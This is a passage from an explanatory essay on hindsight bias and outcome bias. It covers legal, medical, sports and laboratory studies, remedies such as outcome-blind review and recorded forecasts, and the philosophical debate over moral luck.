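| Hearing before any flood | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |
| Trial after the flood | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| Trial with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

A majority of the trial participants therefore condemned a choice that three-quarters of the hearing participants would have made. The warning made no detectable difference. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that participants may have ignored it, and note that experiments that succeeded in reducing the bias had required people to write down reasons for other outcomes instead of just asking them to imagine some. The groups were small, so the size of the main effect is uncertain. The difference between the hearing and both trials combined was 33 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 54.

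The evidence favoured the city. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the past 60 years, or 8.3%, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. A flood also required ice, debris or a loose boat to block the water. Someone could still have put the chance of a flood above 10%, because nobody had seen how the river behaved with this bridge across it, but the hearing participants do not look careless in light of the testimony.

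Trial participants also gave higher probabilities for a flood. However, the questionnaire asked for the chance of a preventable flood "in any year", and a flood in the bridge's first winter is legitimate evidence about that chance. The flood still should not have influenced the verdict, because the judge had told participants to use only what the city knew when it decided.

The study can't show how the flood influenced the verdicts. Participants who found the city liable estimated the probability of a flood at 17.8% on average, close to the 15.9% given by those at the hearing who wanted the operator. The flood may have raised participants' estimates above 10%, which would be hindsight bias, or it may have persuaded them that the city was at fault, and they then chose a probability to match. Kamin and Rachlinski favour hindsight bias but acknowledge that it's unclear whether the estimate or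 the verdict came first. A trial also encourages people to assign blame, unlike a planning meeting.

They warn that biased verdicts will make people spend too much on precautions. With the numbers in their experiment, this need not happen. If the true chance of a flood is 5%, a city that expects to lose every lawsuit will pay an average of $50,000 a year in damages. That is less than the operator costs, so the city would have no financial reason to hire one, even though it would pay for floods that were not its fault. Overspending is more likely where extra care makes a finding of negligence less likely.

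### Judges and patents

Kamin and Rachlinski also describe an earlier study by Casper, Benedict and Perry about people suing the police over a search. The legality of a search does not depend on what the police find. Yet students and adults called for jury service sympathised more with the person suing when the police had found nothing than when they had found damning evidence.

In experiments, hindsight bias has affected judges' views of how likely an outcome was, but has had little effect on their rulings about police searches. In 2001, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich published a survey of 167 American federal magistrate judges, who read about a case and one of three supposed outcomes of the appeal. Judges were more likely to choose an outcome as the one to expect if they had read that it occurred. In later experiments, the same researchers asked judges whether the police had had sufficient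 grounds for a search. Judges who knew that the search had uncovered evidence thought this result had been more likely, but they ruled much as other judges did. The law on searches is detailed, so judges may have relied on its rules instead of their own sense of how likely the discovery had been.

An inventor can get a patent only if the invention would not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field before the application, but whoever decides this has already seen the solution. Mandel points out in *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016) that neither Congress nor the courts have ever defined "obvious", whereas negligence law at least has Hand's formula.

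In *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006), Mandel found through an experiment that hindsight distorted decisions about patents more than it distorted other legal judgments. Jury instructions that warned about hindsight did not help, and the courts' existing tests for obviousness did not seem to solve the problem either. If the same happens in real cases, courts and examiners reject some inventions that deserve patents.

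In his 2016 article, Mandel compared real decisions by the federal courts with those of the patent office, where many of the judges have technical training. He found tentative evidence that technically trained people show slightly less hindsight bias, but they did not seem any better at taking the perspective of a person of ordinary skill. Such comparisons are weak evidence about bias because the two institutions decide different cases. Parties choose which disputes to pursue, so a difference in decisions may reflect a difference in the patents.

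### The L'Aquila trial

An Italian case shows how hard it is to identify bias in a single verdict. On 6 April 2009, after months of smaller tremors, an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila. A government commission on major risks had met there six days earlier to discuss the tremors. Around the time of the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy.

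In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution had accused them of assessing the risk superficially and giving reassurance that led some residents to stay indoors when they would otherwise have gone outside. Many reports wrongly said that the court had punished them for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld that judgment in November 2015.

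We can't tell from this case whether hindsight bias affected the first verdict or whether the appeal corrected it. Caplan and colleagues could change the outcome in their case files while keeping the conduct the same, but nobody can do that here, because without the earthquake there would have been no trial. The first court might have convicted because it overestimated how foreseeable the danger was, or because it judged the reassurance careless on grounds that had nothing to do with the deaths. The appeal judges also knew about the earthquake, so their decision doesn't show how a court unaware of it would have ruled. They may have disagreed with the first court about the law, about who was responsible for the reassurance, or about whether it caused the deaths.

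People also learn about disasters from accounts written afterwards. In a 2018 study, Oeberst and colleagues compared versions of Wikipedia articles from before and after a range of events. Most articles showed no sign of hindsight bias, but those about disasters presented the event as more foreseeable once it had happened. In a separate experiment, people who read biased articles showed more hindsight bias, including those who already knew about the event. An investigator who relies on such an account may therefore pick up its bias.

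### Narrow defeats and shots off the post

In *For What It's Worth*, van Ours (2025) studied managerial changes at clubs in Europe's five main football leagues from the 2017/18 season to 2024/25. He found that clubs responded to recent results rather than to measures of how well the team was playing. This looks like outcome bias, but a club may have seen something the measures missed, such as players losing trust in the manager.

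Researchers can avoid this difficulty by finding cases in which success or failure depended on something close to chance. The successful and unsuccessful groups should then be alike, on average, in skill, effort and even qualities that nobody recorded. If others treat the groups differently, the result itself must be the cause.

Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, applied this idea to 5,661 games of American football over 25 seasons. They examined how often each team passed the ball instead of running with it. Coaches kept to their previous strategy more after narrow wins than after narrow losses, although narrow wins and narrow losses are equally poor predictors of future success. Coaches also changed their attacking strategy in response to their defence's performance. Strong teams showed less of the bias.

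A simple model describes what the coaches may be doing. A coach starts with some odds that his plan is the right one and uses Bayes's rule to update them from the final margin. An outcome-biased coach also multiplies those odds by a number α greater than 1 after a win and divides them by α after a loss, although the margin already contains all the information in the result. As an invented example, suppose the right plan wins by three points on average, the wrong plan loses by three, and margins have a standard deviation of 12. The likelihood ratio is about 1.04 for a one-point win and 0.96 for a one-point loss. A coach who was 60% sure of his plan should be 61% sure after the win and 59% sure after the loss, and should keep the plan both times. If α is 2, he will be 76% sure after the win but only 42% sure after the loss, so he will change his plan after the loss. The model predicts a sudden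 jump in plan changes between narrow wins and narrow losses, and little difference between biased and unbiased coaches after very clear results.

In the later version of *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, published in 2015, Lefgren and colleagues found that professional basketball coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. They used more than 20,000 games, according to one of them in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*. Teams that lost by one point won almost the same share of their previous five games, and of their next five, as teams that won by one point.

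Free throws, the unopposed shots a team receives after certain fouls, provided another test, because a coach has almost no influence over how accurately the opposing team takes them. Betting odds barely predict which team will be luckier with free throws, which suggests that nobody else can predict it well either. Yet coaches were about half a percentage point more likely to change their line-up for the next game if opponents scored from 80% of their free throws instead of 70%.

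These results show that the outcome changed what coaches did, but not necessarily that it misled them. Clubs often dismiss coaches after defeats, so a coach who knows that a one-point loss means little may still change his line-up to show the owners that he is doing something. In that case, the owners would be biased, and the coach would be responding sensibly to their bias.

*Replication* (2023), an independent test of the basketball finding, confirmed it for the men's professional league and also found outcome bias in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football. In some cases the effect had weakened over time.

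In football, a shot that hits the goalpost can bounce in or out, so very similar shots can succeed or fail. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, compared shots that went in off the post or crossbar with shots that bounced out. According to an article about the study in The Conversation, 2,387 shots went in and 10,679 bounced out, and the study matched shots taken from within 45 centimetres of each other. The players had performed equally well on average, but those who scored received much higher ratings from journalists and more playing time in the next match.

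The ratings are open to interpretation, because a journalist may reasonably reward a valuable goal as well as good play. Playing time is better evidence of bias, because it should depend on the player's likely future performance, which the goal did not predict. The University of Technology Sydney (2019), where Page worked, reported that the effect was larger when the goal decided the match and when the player was still establishing himself. A coach knows less about a newer player, so he has more reason to learn from that player's results, but a lucky bounce is not evidence of how well the player will perform.

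When it is nearly random who succeeds, later differences between those who succeeded and those who failed show that success mattered, but not always that anyone's judgment was poor. The Conversation reports that young Dutch researchers who only just qualified for a grant were 50% more likely to become professors than those who only just missed out. Later committees may have mistaken luck for merit, but a grant also gives a researcher money and time, which a footballer doesn't get from a shot off the post.

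### Punishing an unlucky roll

Brownback and Kuhn used dice in their laboratory experiment with students, mentioned earlier, so they knew that the result was random. One player won $6 if a die showed one of her winning numbers. She started with one number, and a second player, the agent, could buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. After seeing how many he had bought, she could take up to $4 from him, paying 25 cents for each dollar.

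Players who saw the roll first took about $1.50 on average from agents after losing and about 50 cents after winning. Brownback and Kuhn calculate that these players punished bad luck as heavily as a fall in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. Players in another group chose the punishment before seeing the roll, and their punishments depended twice as much on the agent's effort. Taking a dollar from agents led those who had bought fewer than four numbers to buy more in the next round, but led those who had bought all four to buy fewer.

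Disappointment at losing can't be the only cause, because Brownback and Kuhn also recruited people online who had no stake in the roll, and they punished bad luck just as heavily. Other participants guessed an agent's average effort over the whole experiment. They guessed lower if they had seen him in an unlucky round, by as much as if they had seen him make an effort 0.25 standard deviations lower.

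Few players tried to keep luck from affecting their judgment. Nearly 90% chose to see the roll before deciding on a punishment when looking was free, and 30% were willing to pay to see it. Agents seem to have understood the bias better. When they could decide whether to reveal the roll, they were almost twice as likely to reveal good luck as bad. Company managers who choose when to publish results can be similarly selective.

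### Do laboratory effects carry over?

Many professionals are biased in the same direction as students, but the size of the effect varies widely. Kamin and Rachlinski found a difference equivalent to a d of about 0.8, roughly twice the average for hindsight bias in the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues. The basketball effect is probably much smaller. If coaches changed their line-ups after 30% of close wins (an illustrative figure), a 17% increase would mean changes after about 35% of close losses, or a d of about 0.13.

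Experiments tend to give participants one case and one striking result, with little else to consider. A coach has watched the whole game and knows his players, so the result should influence his judgment less. Small effects can still add up when people make the same kind of decision repeatedly. Lefgren and colleagues estimated that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season, according to their university, BYU.

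Courts are harder to assess. The law article *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* accepts that both biases make people judge earlier conduct more harshly, but its subtitle, "Avoiding Premature Conclusions", suggests caution about inferring that courts reach the wrong verdicts. Unlike the participants in the flood experiment, real jurors deliberate together and hear which side has to prove its case. Kamin and Rachlinski say that leaving out the burden of proof may have enlarged the effect they found. They add that most civil cases settle before trial, so the judgments of lawyers and mediators, whom their experiment did not include, often matter most.

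## What reduces these biases?

Baron and Hershey described two ways an outcome can affect a reviewer's verdict, and a remedy can target either one. It can correct her estimate of the risk, or it can stop the result from affecting her rating directly. Researchers have mostly tested remedies for hindsight bias, by checking whether people's probability estimates move closer to those of people who don't know the outcome. They have tested remedies for outcome bias much less. Hiding the result from the reviewer should prevent both biases, but it takes effort to organise and may be impossible after a widely reported accident.

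### Warnings and expertise

The simplest remedy is to tell people about the bias. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, Fischhoff's retrospective on the work that followed his 1975 paper, concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. The warning in Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment made no detectable difference either. That result is weak evidence on its own, because with about 25 people in each group, it is also compatible with the warning reducing liability verdicts by almost 30 percentage points.

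In the experiment that reversed the usual order of the memory design, the researchers told all 90 participants in advance how estimates made in hindsight typically differ from those made in foresight. Participants still gave an average of 58.9% to outcomes they had read about and 49.8% to outcomes they had not, a difference (d = 0.36) close to the averages in the two meta-analyses. They were also poor at noticing their own bias. When asked whether an answer resembled a typical foresight or hindsight judgment, they replied much the same whether or not they had read the outcome. People learn from a warning which way they are likely to err but not how far, and they have little reason to change an answer if they notice no bias in it.

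The evidence on outcome bias is less direct. In Baron and Hershey's Experiment 4, students who said that outcomes should not count still rated decisions higher when those decisions turned out well, even though they already accepted what they would have learned from a warning.

According to Roese and Vohs, expertise might help because experts should make better forecasts, which leaves less room for a shift toward the outcome, and should remember those forecasts better. However, the two meta-analyses disagree. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less hindsight bias among experts, while Guilbault and colleagues, with more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation. An experiment with physicians suggests that experts are most at risk when the outcome is surprising, and surprising outcomes are often the ones that lead to an inquiry. The physicians showed hindsight bias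 only for the two diagnoses that uninformed colleagues had considered least likely. Those who had read that one of these was correct were two to three times as likely to choose it as the uninformed colleagues were.

### Explaining how things could have gone differently

Consider-the-opposite means asking people to explain how a different outcome could have occurred. Slovic and Fischhoff tried this in 1977 with reports of scientific research, such as an attempt to alter a hurricane with a chemical, which could have made the storm stronger or weaker. People who learned a result tended to think they would have predicted it, but the effect was smaller when the researchers made them consider how the study could have turned out otherwise. Chen and colleagues repeated only the first of these experiments. They found the bias again, but their replication provides no evidence about the remedy.

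In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues tested the remedy on 194 neuropsychologists. Participants read a case history and estimated the probability of each of three diagnoses. Some did not know which was correct. Others were told that a particular diagnosis was correct and asked for the estimates they would have made without knowing. The researchers also asked some participants to write down a reason each diagnosis might be right, including those that had turned out to be wrong. Roese and Vohs report that this reduced hindsight bias but did not remove it.

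Knowing an outcome strengthens memories that fit it. Roese and Vohs argue that looking for reasons the outcome could have been different counteracts this by bringing other facts and possible causes to mind. For example, a reviewer of the heart case might write that the patient was only 55 and that 92% of such patients survive the operation.

Asking people for too many ways an event could have turned out differently can make hindsight bias worse. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) showed this with Fischhoff's passage about the Gurkha war. In the second experiment, 79 students estimated the probability that one side would win. Most had read that this side did win, and had to answer as if they didn't know. Some of them first listed thoughts about how the other side could have won.

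| What students read and did | Average probability given to the side in question |
|---|---|
| No outcome | 48.3% |
| Outcome, no thoughts | 58.2% |
| Outcome, asked for two thoughts | 54.3% |
| Outcome, asked for ten thoughts | 68.0% |

Knowing the outcome added 9.9 points to the estimate when students listed no thoughts, and 19.7 points when they tried to list ten. Those asked for ten listed almost nine on average, and their median difficulty rating was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3 for students asked for two. Sanna and colleagues think students took the difficulty as a sign that the war could not easily have ended differently.

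Listing two thoughts appears to have reduced the bias from 9.9 points to 6.0, but the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about −5 to 13 points, so listing two thoughts might have removed the bias completely or made it somewhat worse. Sanna and colleagues say that it reduced hindsight bias, and they base this claim on the lack of a significant difference between these students' estimates and those of uninformed students. In their first experiment, however, students who listed two thoughts gave the losing side 10.5 points less than uninformed students did. That difference is as large as the ordinary hindsight bias in the second experiment, and it failed to reach significance only because the groups were small, with 17 and 20 students.

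*Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports similar results for a college football game and the American presidential election of 2000. Listing 12 ways in which events could have gone differently increased hindsight bias, except when people attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge. The bias then tended to decrease. A reviewer who struggles to think of alternatives should therefore ask whether she knows too little about the case. Roese and Vohs recommend considering no more than two or three alternatives.

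All these experiments measured how likely or predictable an outcome seemed, so they don't show whether the exercise helps a reviewer who accepts the 8% risk but still rates the physician lower because the patient died. That reviewer might do better to write down how she would have rated the same decision if the patient had lived. Baron and Hershey's Experiment 1 gives this idea some indirect support, since students who saw both endings often repeated their first rating, but it did not test the idea as a remedy.

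### Recovering the earlier view

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* suggests that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might reduce hindsight bias. In one experiment, some people tried to tell whether a blurred photograph contained a human. Others saw the clear version and estimated how many of the first group had thought a human was there, and their estimates showed hindsight bias. The bias shrank when the researchers showed them where the first group had looked. For a medical case, the equivalent might be a record of which test results the physician opened and in what order.

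The wording of the task also matters. When the 90 participants in the reversed experiment reread a case without its outcome and were asked not to use that outcome, their average estimate fell to 49.2%, almost exactly what people gave before they knew the outcome. This may exaggerate how well they recovered the earlier view. Each case had only two possible endings, so anyone who ignored the outcome and had no other opinion could have answered 50%.

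Two weeks later, 64 of the participants judged the cases again without the outcomes on the page. They put an outcome's probability at 54.2% if they had last judged the case without knowing the outcome, and at 63.2% if they had last judged it knowing the outcome. Their most recent answers seem to have influenced the new ones. Before writing a verdict, a reviewer who already knows the result should therefore try to reconstruct how the decision looked without it, because the verdict may shape what she later remembers.

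A forecast written down before the event is a more reliable record of what someone expected than a later reconstruction. In *Hindsight*, Collins describes clinicopathologic conferences, where a physician discusses a difficult case and proposes a diagnosis before a pathologist announces the correct one. The physician is often wrong, and many in the audience then think the diagnosis was easy. In 1988, Dawson and colleagues interrupted eight of these conferences to collect probability estimates and compare those made before and after the announcement. They did this to measure hindsight bias, but hospitals could use the same interruption to reduce it, because a physician who had written down 15% for the correct diagnosis would find it hard to claim afterward that it had been obvious.

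A written record of predictions helps only if people consult it. Fischhoff and Beyth's students had all written down their predictions about Nixon's visits and still misremembered them. A record also does little to reduce outcome bias, which appears even when people know the risk.

A large number of forecasts also allows a hospital to learn from outcomes without reading too much into any one of them. If a surgeon records an 8% risk of death for each of 500 operations, about 40 patients should die. If the forecasts are accurate and the deaths are independent, the number would fall between about 28 and 52 in 95% of such series. Sixty deaths would suggest that the forecasts were too low or that something had gone wrong with the care. The same comparison discourages surgeons from exaggerating every risk to protect themselves, because fewer of their patients would then die than they had forecast.

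### Keeping the result from the reviewer

In an outcome-blind review, people evaluate a decision without knowing how it turned out. The method doesn't depend on reviewers noticing their own bias, because they have no knowledge of the result to correct for. The uninformed groups in hindsight experiments do much the same thing, so their answers suggest how much such reviews could change judgments. In the flood experiment, people who had not heard of a flood were 33 percentage points less likely to reject the city's choice than those who had.

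A hospital could review the decision to operate on the heart patient as follows:

1. A coordinator who has no say in the verdict collects the records that existed before the operation, including test results, notes and any estimate of the risk.
2. The coordinator removes the result and everything that hints at it, such as later notes or a statement the physician made after the patient died.
3. The coordinator mixes the file with others from similar operations, some of which succeeded.
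4. Each reviewer works alone. She estimates the risk of death from the file, rates the decision and gives her reasons.
5. The coordinator stores the dated verdicts and only then reveals the result.
6. A reviewer may add a second verdict if the result has revealed something about the decision. She has to say what it revealed, and her first verdict stays on record.

The coordinator can check the blinding by asking reviewers to guess the result before learning it. If half the patients in the files survived, careful reviewers may guess right somewhat more than half the time, because sicker patients are more likely to die. If they are nearly always right, the files probably contain hints about the result that the coordinator missed. In the lawsuit over the missed tumour, an expert could have read the first X-ray mixed in with other patients' X-rays, without knowing who later developed cancer.

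Some courts split trials into stages, so that the jury decides whether the defendant is liable before it hears how badly the plaintiff was hurt. This could keep the severity of the injury, which affected judgments in the survey by Caplan and colleagues, from affecting the verdict. But the blinding is only partial, because jurors know that there would be no lawsuit if nothing had gone wrong. Even if the court withholds the actual injury, jurors may also need to know how much harm a reasonable person would have expected, since Hand's formula for negligence depends on it.

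Scientific journals can hide results more completely by judging a study before the results exist. For a registered report, reviewers assess the research question and methods, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever it finds, if the researchers follow their plan. In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Editors' preference for positive results is only one possible reason for the gap. Researchers may also leave disappointing findings unpublished, try several analyses until one gives a positive result, or choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt.

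### Leaks and lost information

Reviewers can work out the result from the choice of cases. If a hospital reviews only failed operations, they will know the operation failed even if the death is removed from the file. Including successful operations solves this problem and also uncovers bad decisions that happened to turn out well. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, a hospital that reviewed the 112 failures and an equal number of randomly chosen successes would have to do twice as many reviews, but would expect to find another 19 or so careless decisions among the successes.

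Blinding is harder when the case is widely known, as after a major accident or a publicised AI incident. The coordinator can look for reviewers elsewhere or change identifying details, but some cases are too well known for either to work. A partial solution is to ask specialists who don't know the outcome how risky the decision looked, then give their estimates to the people judging it. This would address hindsight bias but do little to reduce outcome bias.

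Blinding can also remove legitimate evidence, since an outcome may help to establish what happened, as Wittlin argues. To deal with this, the hospital can have investigators who know the result look for missing facts. The coordinator adds a fact to the file if the physician knew it or should have found it out. Separate reviewers then judge the decision without learning what prompted the investigation. Investigators may still search harder after a death, and an unusually detailed file can itself suggest that something went wrong, so the investigators should examine successful cases just as thoroughly.

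### Holding people to account for how they decided

An organisation can also require people to justify how they reached a decision rather than its outcome. This process accountability changes people's incentives before they decide. If the owners of a basketball club asked the coach to explain his choice of players after wins as well as losses, he would have less reason to change the line-up after a one-point defeat just to look decisive.

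Whether judging people by their methods instead of their outcomes improves decisions depends on how much they can learn from the outcomes. In a large forecasting tournament, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned forecasters to be held accountable for their methods, their accuracy or both. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable only for their methods, although accountability for methods led people to share more useful knowledge. The forecasters answered many questions and soon learned whether they were right, so luck largely averaged out. Luck doesn't average out in an inquiry into a single death, so the tournament gives little reason to judge a surgeon by that result.

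The usual objection to process standards is that they reward paperwork. Baron and Hershey's cancer cases support this objection, because students strongly preferred a pointless X-ray to the correct decision to skip it. Hiding the patient's diagnosis would not have corrected this preference, because the students misunderstood the decision itself. A physician who expected such reviewers would have a reason to order useless tests and document the results. A better standard would be whether a test could have changed the treatment. The hospital should set that standard before anything goes wrong, since hindsight can also influence what people think the rules should have required.

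### Which remedies have the best support?

The table ranks the remedies by how strongly the evidence suggests that they make judgments less dependent on the outcome.

| Remedy | Bias it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-blind review | Both | Many experiments show how judgments differ without the outcome, but they don't test the full procedure in a working organisation |
| Consider-the-opposite, with two or three alternatives | Hindsight bias | Several experiments, including one with clinicians, found a partial reduction, but asking for many alternatives can backfire |
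| Recorded forecasts | Hindsight bias | A record corrects a false memory if people consult it, but its effect on verdicts is less certain |
| Reconstructing the earlier view | Hindsight bias | Individual experiments found a reduction, but it may partly reflect what participants thought the researchers wanted |
| Process accountability | Mainly outcome bias | The case for it rests mostly on incentives, and accountability for results can work better when people make many forecasts |
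| Warnings | Both | No discernible effect on hindsight bias, and people who reject the use of outcomes still show outcome bias |

An organisation can combine several of these remedies with little effort if it prepares before the result is known. A reviewer who already knows the result can still consult recorded forecasts and write down two ways the case could have ended differently. But if the decision maker recorded no estimate of the risk, a colleague who does not know the result can probably estimate it better than the reviewer can.

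## Can luck make one act more blameworthy than another?

Two truck drivers neglect to have their brakes checked. A child runs in front of one truck, the driver can't stop in time, and the child dies. Nobody runs in front of the other truck, and its driver gets home safely. Reviewers free of outcome bias would agree that the two drivers decided equally badly, but they could still disagree about whether the one who killed a child deserves more blame.

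Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, discusses a case like this. He speaks of moral luck when an important part of what someone does depends on factors beyond his control and we still judge him morally for it. Three claims about the drivers all seem plausible, but they can't all be true:

1. One person is more blameworthy than another only if they differ in something they controlled.
2. The two drivers controlled the same things. Both neglected their brakes, and neither could decide whether a child would run into the road.
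3. The driver who killed the child is more blameworthy.

Philosophers call the first claim the control principle. Together with the second, it implies that the drivers are equally blameworthy, which contradicts the third. The second claim is true because the example makes the drivers equally careless, so a solution has to reject the first or third claim, or show that the third treats two different ideas as one.

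According to Nagel, a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible but has no reason to reproach himself. If he had been even slightly negligent, he would blame himself for the death, although he would have blamed himself only a little for the same negligence had no child appeared. Similarly, the law punishes attempted murder less than murder, even if the victim survived only because a bird flew into the path of the bullet.

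Nagel suggests that blame in such cases seems to correspond to a person's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. This explains why the faultless driver gets no blame however bad the accident is. But it can only be a rough description, because it also implies that a careless driver who harms nobody deserves no blame.

Hindsight bias can't easily explain all of these judgments, because people can make some of them before they know the outcome. Nagel imagines someone who has carelessly left a baby in a bath with the water running. As she runs upstairs, she already knows that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned, but has merely been careless if it has not.

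### Gauguin's choice and other kinds of luck

Bernard Williams, who coined the phrase "moral luck", was more interested in whether a choice was justified than in how much blame it deserved. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes his main example, a painter loosely based on Paul Gauguin who abandons his family for his art. Williams thought only success could justify this choice, and the painter couldn't know in advance whether he would succeed. A career-ending injury on the voyage to Tahiti would not have shown the choice was wrong, but failing as a painter would have.

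Williams concluded that either moral value sometimes depends on luck or it is not the highest kind of value. A critic could reply that the quality of the painter's decision in Williams's example depended on his prospects at the time, not on what he went on to paint. Nagel accepts that we can judge such choices by what people could have known, but denies that this is the only moral judgment to make. He thinks the outcome partly determines what a person has done.

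Drivers and painters face resultant luck, which is luck in how one's actions turn out. Nagel distinguishes three other kinds. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations one faces. For example, a man who became an officer in a concentration camp might have lived harmlessly if the Nazis had never come to power. Constitutive luck is luck in one's character, such as a tendency to envy, and causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what one does. Outcome bias and hindsight bias directly involve only resultant luck, but the other kinds matter because an argument against one kind may count against them all.

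### Are the drivers equally blameworthy?

One solution is to reject the third claim. Kant held that the worth of a good will does not depend on what it achieves, and Nagel presumes Kant would have said the same of a bad will. Adam Smith thought everyone accepts this in the abstract but few people follow it in particular cases.

Anyone who takes this view has to explain why the unlucky driver seems worse. Perhaps people mistakenly infer from the accident that he was more careless, even though both drivers in the example are equally careless. Another explanation is hindsight bias.

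*Cognitive biases and moral luck* argues that attempts to explain these intuitions as biases face empirical problems, and that their philosophical significance would be unclear even if they succeeded. The second objection is hard to answer because calling the extra blame a bias assumes that the outcome should not count, which is the point in dispute. An error about risk is different, because even someone who believes in moral luck can agree that a reviewer overestimated how likely the accident was.

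Luck also affects what people intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* points out that luck can affect every factor on which people's actions depend. A coughing fit can interrupt a decision, and the camp officer might never have formed his intentions if he had lived in another country. If people are blameworthy only for what luck has not influenced, they may be blameworthy for little. Someone who considers the drivers equally blameworthy could answer that resultant luck is different because it operates after the person has chosen. That distinction is reasonable, but the control principle alone does not require it.

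### Accepting moral luck

Someone who accepts that the unlucky driver is more blameworthy has to give up or weaken the control principle. A weaker principle might require only that a driver controlled whether he took the risk, even if he didn't control whether it led to a death. The faultless driver would then escape blame, and the two negligent drivers could still deserve different amounts of it.

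This view fits the way many people talk about recklessness and murder, and it doesn't treat a common part of moral life as a mistake. But it makes moral judgment resemble strict liability, the legal rule that a person can be liable for harm without being at fault. Nagel thinks such a rule may be useful in law but seems irrational in morality.

He also denies that cases of moral luck simply refute the control principle, because when we notice a new way someone lacked control, we are usually persuaded that it matters. He therefore offers no solution and regards the conflict as a real feature of how we think about responsibility.

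### Blameworthy for more things

In *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), Michael Zimmerman tried to account for the difference between the drivers without giving up the control principle. He distinguished what someone is blameworthy for (scope) from how blameworthy they are (degree). Both drivers are blameworthy for neglecting their brakes, and the unlucky one is also blameworthy for a death, but they are blameworthy to the same degree. On this view, the third claim seems plausible only because people confuse scope with degree.

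Luck might also change what the drivers owe. The man who killed the child may have to apologise to the parents, help with the costs and answer their questions, while the other driver has nobody to apologise to. Williams describes agent-regret, the regret that a person feels about harm he himself has caused and that a bystander can't feel. Even a faultless driver can feel it, so an outcome can affect someone's relationship with the victim without adding to his blame.

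A defender of moral luck could object that this leaves out what Nagel described. Nagel's driver reproaches himself much more severely after a death, and doesn't merely add the death to a list of things he is to blame for. Zimmerman can answer that severe self-reproach might express grief and a sense of debt as well as blame. Circumstantial luck is a harder problem for him. If how blameworthy people are depends only on what they control, someone who would freely have committed a murder, but never had the opportunity, may be as blameworthy as the murderer. Zimmerman accepted this consequence, which many people would find harder to believe than moral luck, and held that such a person can be blameworthy without there being anything he is blameworthy for.

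The distinction between scope and degree is the most convincing of the three solutions for drivers who made the same choice. It explains why the death matters without treating one man's decision as worse than the other's. But it doesn't prove the control principle, and someone who already rejects that principle doesn't need the distinction.

### Comparing both cases side by side

Philosophers have often assumed that most people share the intuition behind the third claim. In 2008 the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed that moral judgments come from two processes. In his account, judgments of whether an act was wrong or permissible depend mainly on what the person believed and wanted, while judgments of blame and punishment also depend on the harm the person caused. In his experiments, outcomes strongly affected judgments of blame and punishment but only marginally affected judgments of wrongness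 and permissibility. This could explain why people feel torn about the drivers, but it doesn't show which process we should trust.

In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) tested whether people still judge unlucky agents more harshly when comparing them directly with lucky ones. In their story, two mothers, Anna and Beth, each run a bath for a two-year-old son, tell him to stand near the tub and go to answer the phone. Anna returns after five minutes to find that her son has drowned, while Beth finds hers still standing where she left him. In the first study, 196 people each read about one mother. In the second, 95 people read about both and rated them together.

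| Judgment | Effect of outcome, one case each (d) | Effect of outcome, both cases (d) | Rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.30 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

(The paper prints 0.39 for blame in the first column, but its own test statistic implies 0.30.)

The effects on wrongness and punishment were clearly smaller when people saw both mothers. The average effect on blame hardly changed, but it came entirely from the 13% who rated the two mothers differently. Kneer and Machery found similar results for a toymaker who uses untested paint from a supplier that has had problems with lead. In one version three children die, and in the other the paint is safe. When people read both versions, 83% rated him equally blameworthy in each, but only 55% gave him equal punishment.

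They also asked these participants an abstract question about two people who do exactly the same thing in the same frame of mind, but only one of them, by chance, causes great harm. About 83% agreed that both are equally blameworthy, and 64% agreed that they deserve equal punishment.

Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle does not arise, because most people don't hold the third claim. Their results undermine any argument that relies on nearly everyone holding it. But a survey can't show that the claim is false, since the minority who hold it might be right. Participants who read two stories that differ only in their endings can also guess what the researchers are testing, and may repeat a rating to appear consistent.

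The wording of the question matters too. Participants rated how blameworthy each mother was "for leaving her son alone", whereas Nagel's driver blames himself for a death. Someone who agrees with Zimmerman, or even someone who believes in moral luck, could say that Anna and Beth are equally blameworthy for leaving but that only Anna is also blameworthy for what followed. The abstract question partly meets this objection because it asks about the people rather than a particular act. Cushman also pointed out to Kneer and Machery that his questions used "blame" while theirs used "blameworthy". Some unpublished findings suggest that people give outcomes more weight when asked about "blame".

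Punishment is the clearest exception, but it does little to support the third claim, because people may want to punish the unlucky driver more to deter others, for example, while thinking he is no more blameworthy.

### How much of the extra blame comes from hindsight?

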